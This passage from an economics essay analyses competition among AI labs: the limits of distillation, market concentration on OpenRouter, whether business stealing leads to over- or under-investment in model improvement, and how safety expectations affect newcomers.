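If a distilled model has a 0.1 percent chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 5 percent over 50 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. Distillation should therefore work better for short answers than for long programming tasks. Labs also hide or summarize their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy.

Followers can partly solve the first problem with their own reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes. For R1, that stage cost far less than the base model. Strong results, even on long tasks, could therefore come from distillation followed by reinforcement learning, or from good research, published methods and more computing power. Public evidence does not show which of these explanations is right. Comparing a follower's scores on familiar benchmarks with its performance on new,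 long tasks would help distinguish them, because distillation can improve the benchmark scores more.

### Three leading developers and no lasting version

On OpenRouter, only three developers each had more than 5 percent of paid revenue throughout the year to May 2026. Zhang and colleagues put the Herfindahl index, the sum of all developers' squared shares, at 0.35 in the last quarter of that period. Three equal firms would give 0.33. Ford and Stern's example also has two or three firms, but the match is a coincidence because they did not choose their numbers to describe AI.

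Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, with between a third and two thirds of the total. No single model version led for nearly as long, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost its dominance within months. To lead for two years, a developer therefore has to keep replacing its best model with a better one.

Counting tokens instead of dollars gives a very different picture:

| Week beginning | All tokens, trillions | Closed models of four US labs, trillions | Their share |
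|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Taboga estimates that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lost most of their share of tokens in six months, even though use of their models nearly tripled. Their share of revenue probably fell much less. In a study of mid-2025 that Taboga cites, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, the four labs' 23 percent of tokens would bring in about 70 percent of the revenue.

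OpenRouter covers only part of the market, so it cannot show how concentrated the whole market is. Company revenues suggest that the overall leader can change too. OpenAI was far ahead in 2023, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's reported revenue was higher. Part of that gap is due to differences in accounting.

The data fit a market with two levels. A few labs can afford to compete for the strongest model, while many more sell or give away models that are slightly behind. Vipra and Korinek expected this pattern in a 2024 draft, with concentration at the frontier and intense competition behind it. If followers get closer, the two levels may merge. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if open-weight models gained another 0.36 standard deviations on the frontier, the outside option's share would rise from 19 to 39 percent. Labs would then have less revenue to pay for the next frontier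 model.

### Does the race bring too much investment?

A lab that improves its model takes some of its new customers from other labs. It doesn't bear the profit those labs lose, so it may spend more on the improvement than it is worth to everyone together. Economists call this business stealing. However, users usually gain more from a better model than they pay for it, and because the lab can't collect that extra benefit, it may instead spend too little. Whether competition leads to too much investment depends on which effect is larger.

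Zhang and colleagues estimate that business stealing is 0.74 times as large as the benefit to users that the lab doesn't capture. They assume that three equal labs each hold 27 percent of the market and that an outside option, mostly free versions and small models, holds the remaining 19 percent. If one lab improves, it draws customers from its rivals and the outside option in proportion to their shares. Its rivals hold 54 of the 73 percentage points it doesn't already have, so 74 percent of its new customers come from them. The rest come from products that earn no profit, so nobody loses profit when they switch.

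Under the pricing rule in Zhang and colleagues' model, the ratio of the two effects equals this fraction:

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s) = 0.54/0.73 = 0.74,

where s is the lab's share and s₀ the outside option's. For example, an improvement that raises a lab's profit by $100 million costs its rivals about $49 million and gives users about $67 million that they do not pay for. Before rounding, the total gain is about $117 million, or 17 percent more than the lab's own gain. If the improvement costs $110 million, the lab will not make it, although everyone together would benefit.

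The ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.79 after May 2025 as the outside option lost share, and it would fall to 0.51 if open-weight models nearly caught up. Other estimates of price sensitivity and profit margins give values from 0.15 to 0.89. All these values are below one, so the conclusion that labs invest too little holds for each of them.

The result depends on whether the calculation includes rivals' responses. Zhang and colleagues hold rivals' strategies fixed, but if each improvement pushed the other labs to spend more just to regain their customers, much of that spending could cancel out. In their release game, labs do respond to each other and still release less often than would be best for labs and users together, but the game has stable solutions only at some release costs.

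The calculation also holds the number of labs fixed. Each existing lab could be investing too little in its next improvement even if an additional lab would mostly duplicate existing work. In the earlier pricing example with two labs, the second training run cost more than the value it added. But when knowledge spreads to followers, it creates benefits that the original lab can't charge for.

The estimate leaves out harm to people outside the market, which matters most. In the example, the gain to everyone exceeds the lab's profit by only about $17 million. If the improvement caused more than that in expected harm that the lab did not have to pay for, such as damage from cyberattacks, the lab would have too much incentive to invest. A small chance of a very large accident could outweigh all the other terms. The ratio of 0.74 therefore covers only competition for customers and is a poor guide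 to whether AI development as a whole is too fast.

### Safety expectations can help newcomers

Safety also affects how many labs can compete. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models competition between an established company and a new one that has less reputation to lose if its product is not safe enough. The new company can therefore put more weight on performance, and may need far less training data than the incumbent to perform as well. The paper proves this for a simplified statistical model, not for large language models, but the mechanism could apply to any lab that gives up some performance for safety.

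This makes entry easier by letting the newcomer be less safe, an advantage that would disappear if regulators or customers held every developer to the same standard. Some customers already expect more from a newcomer. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public agencies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, and that some buyers are wary of Chinese providers because Chinese laws require cooperation with state intelligence. A less cautious entrant is therefore more likely to win individual developers and small companies than customers with the strictest requirements.
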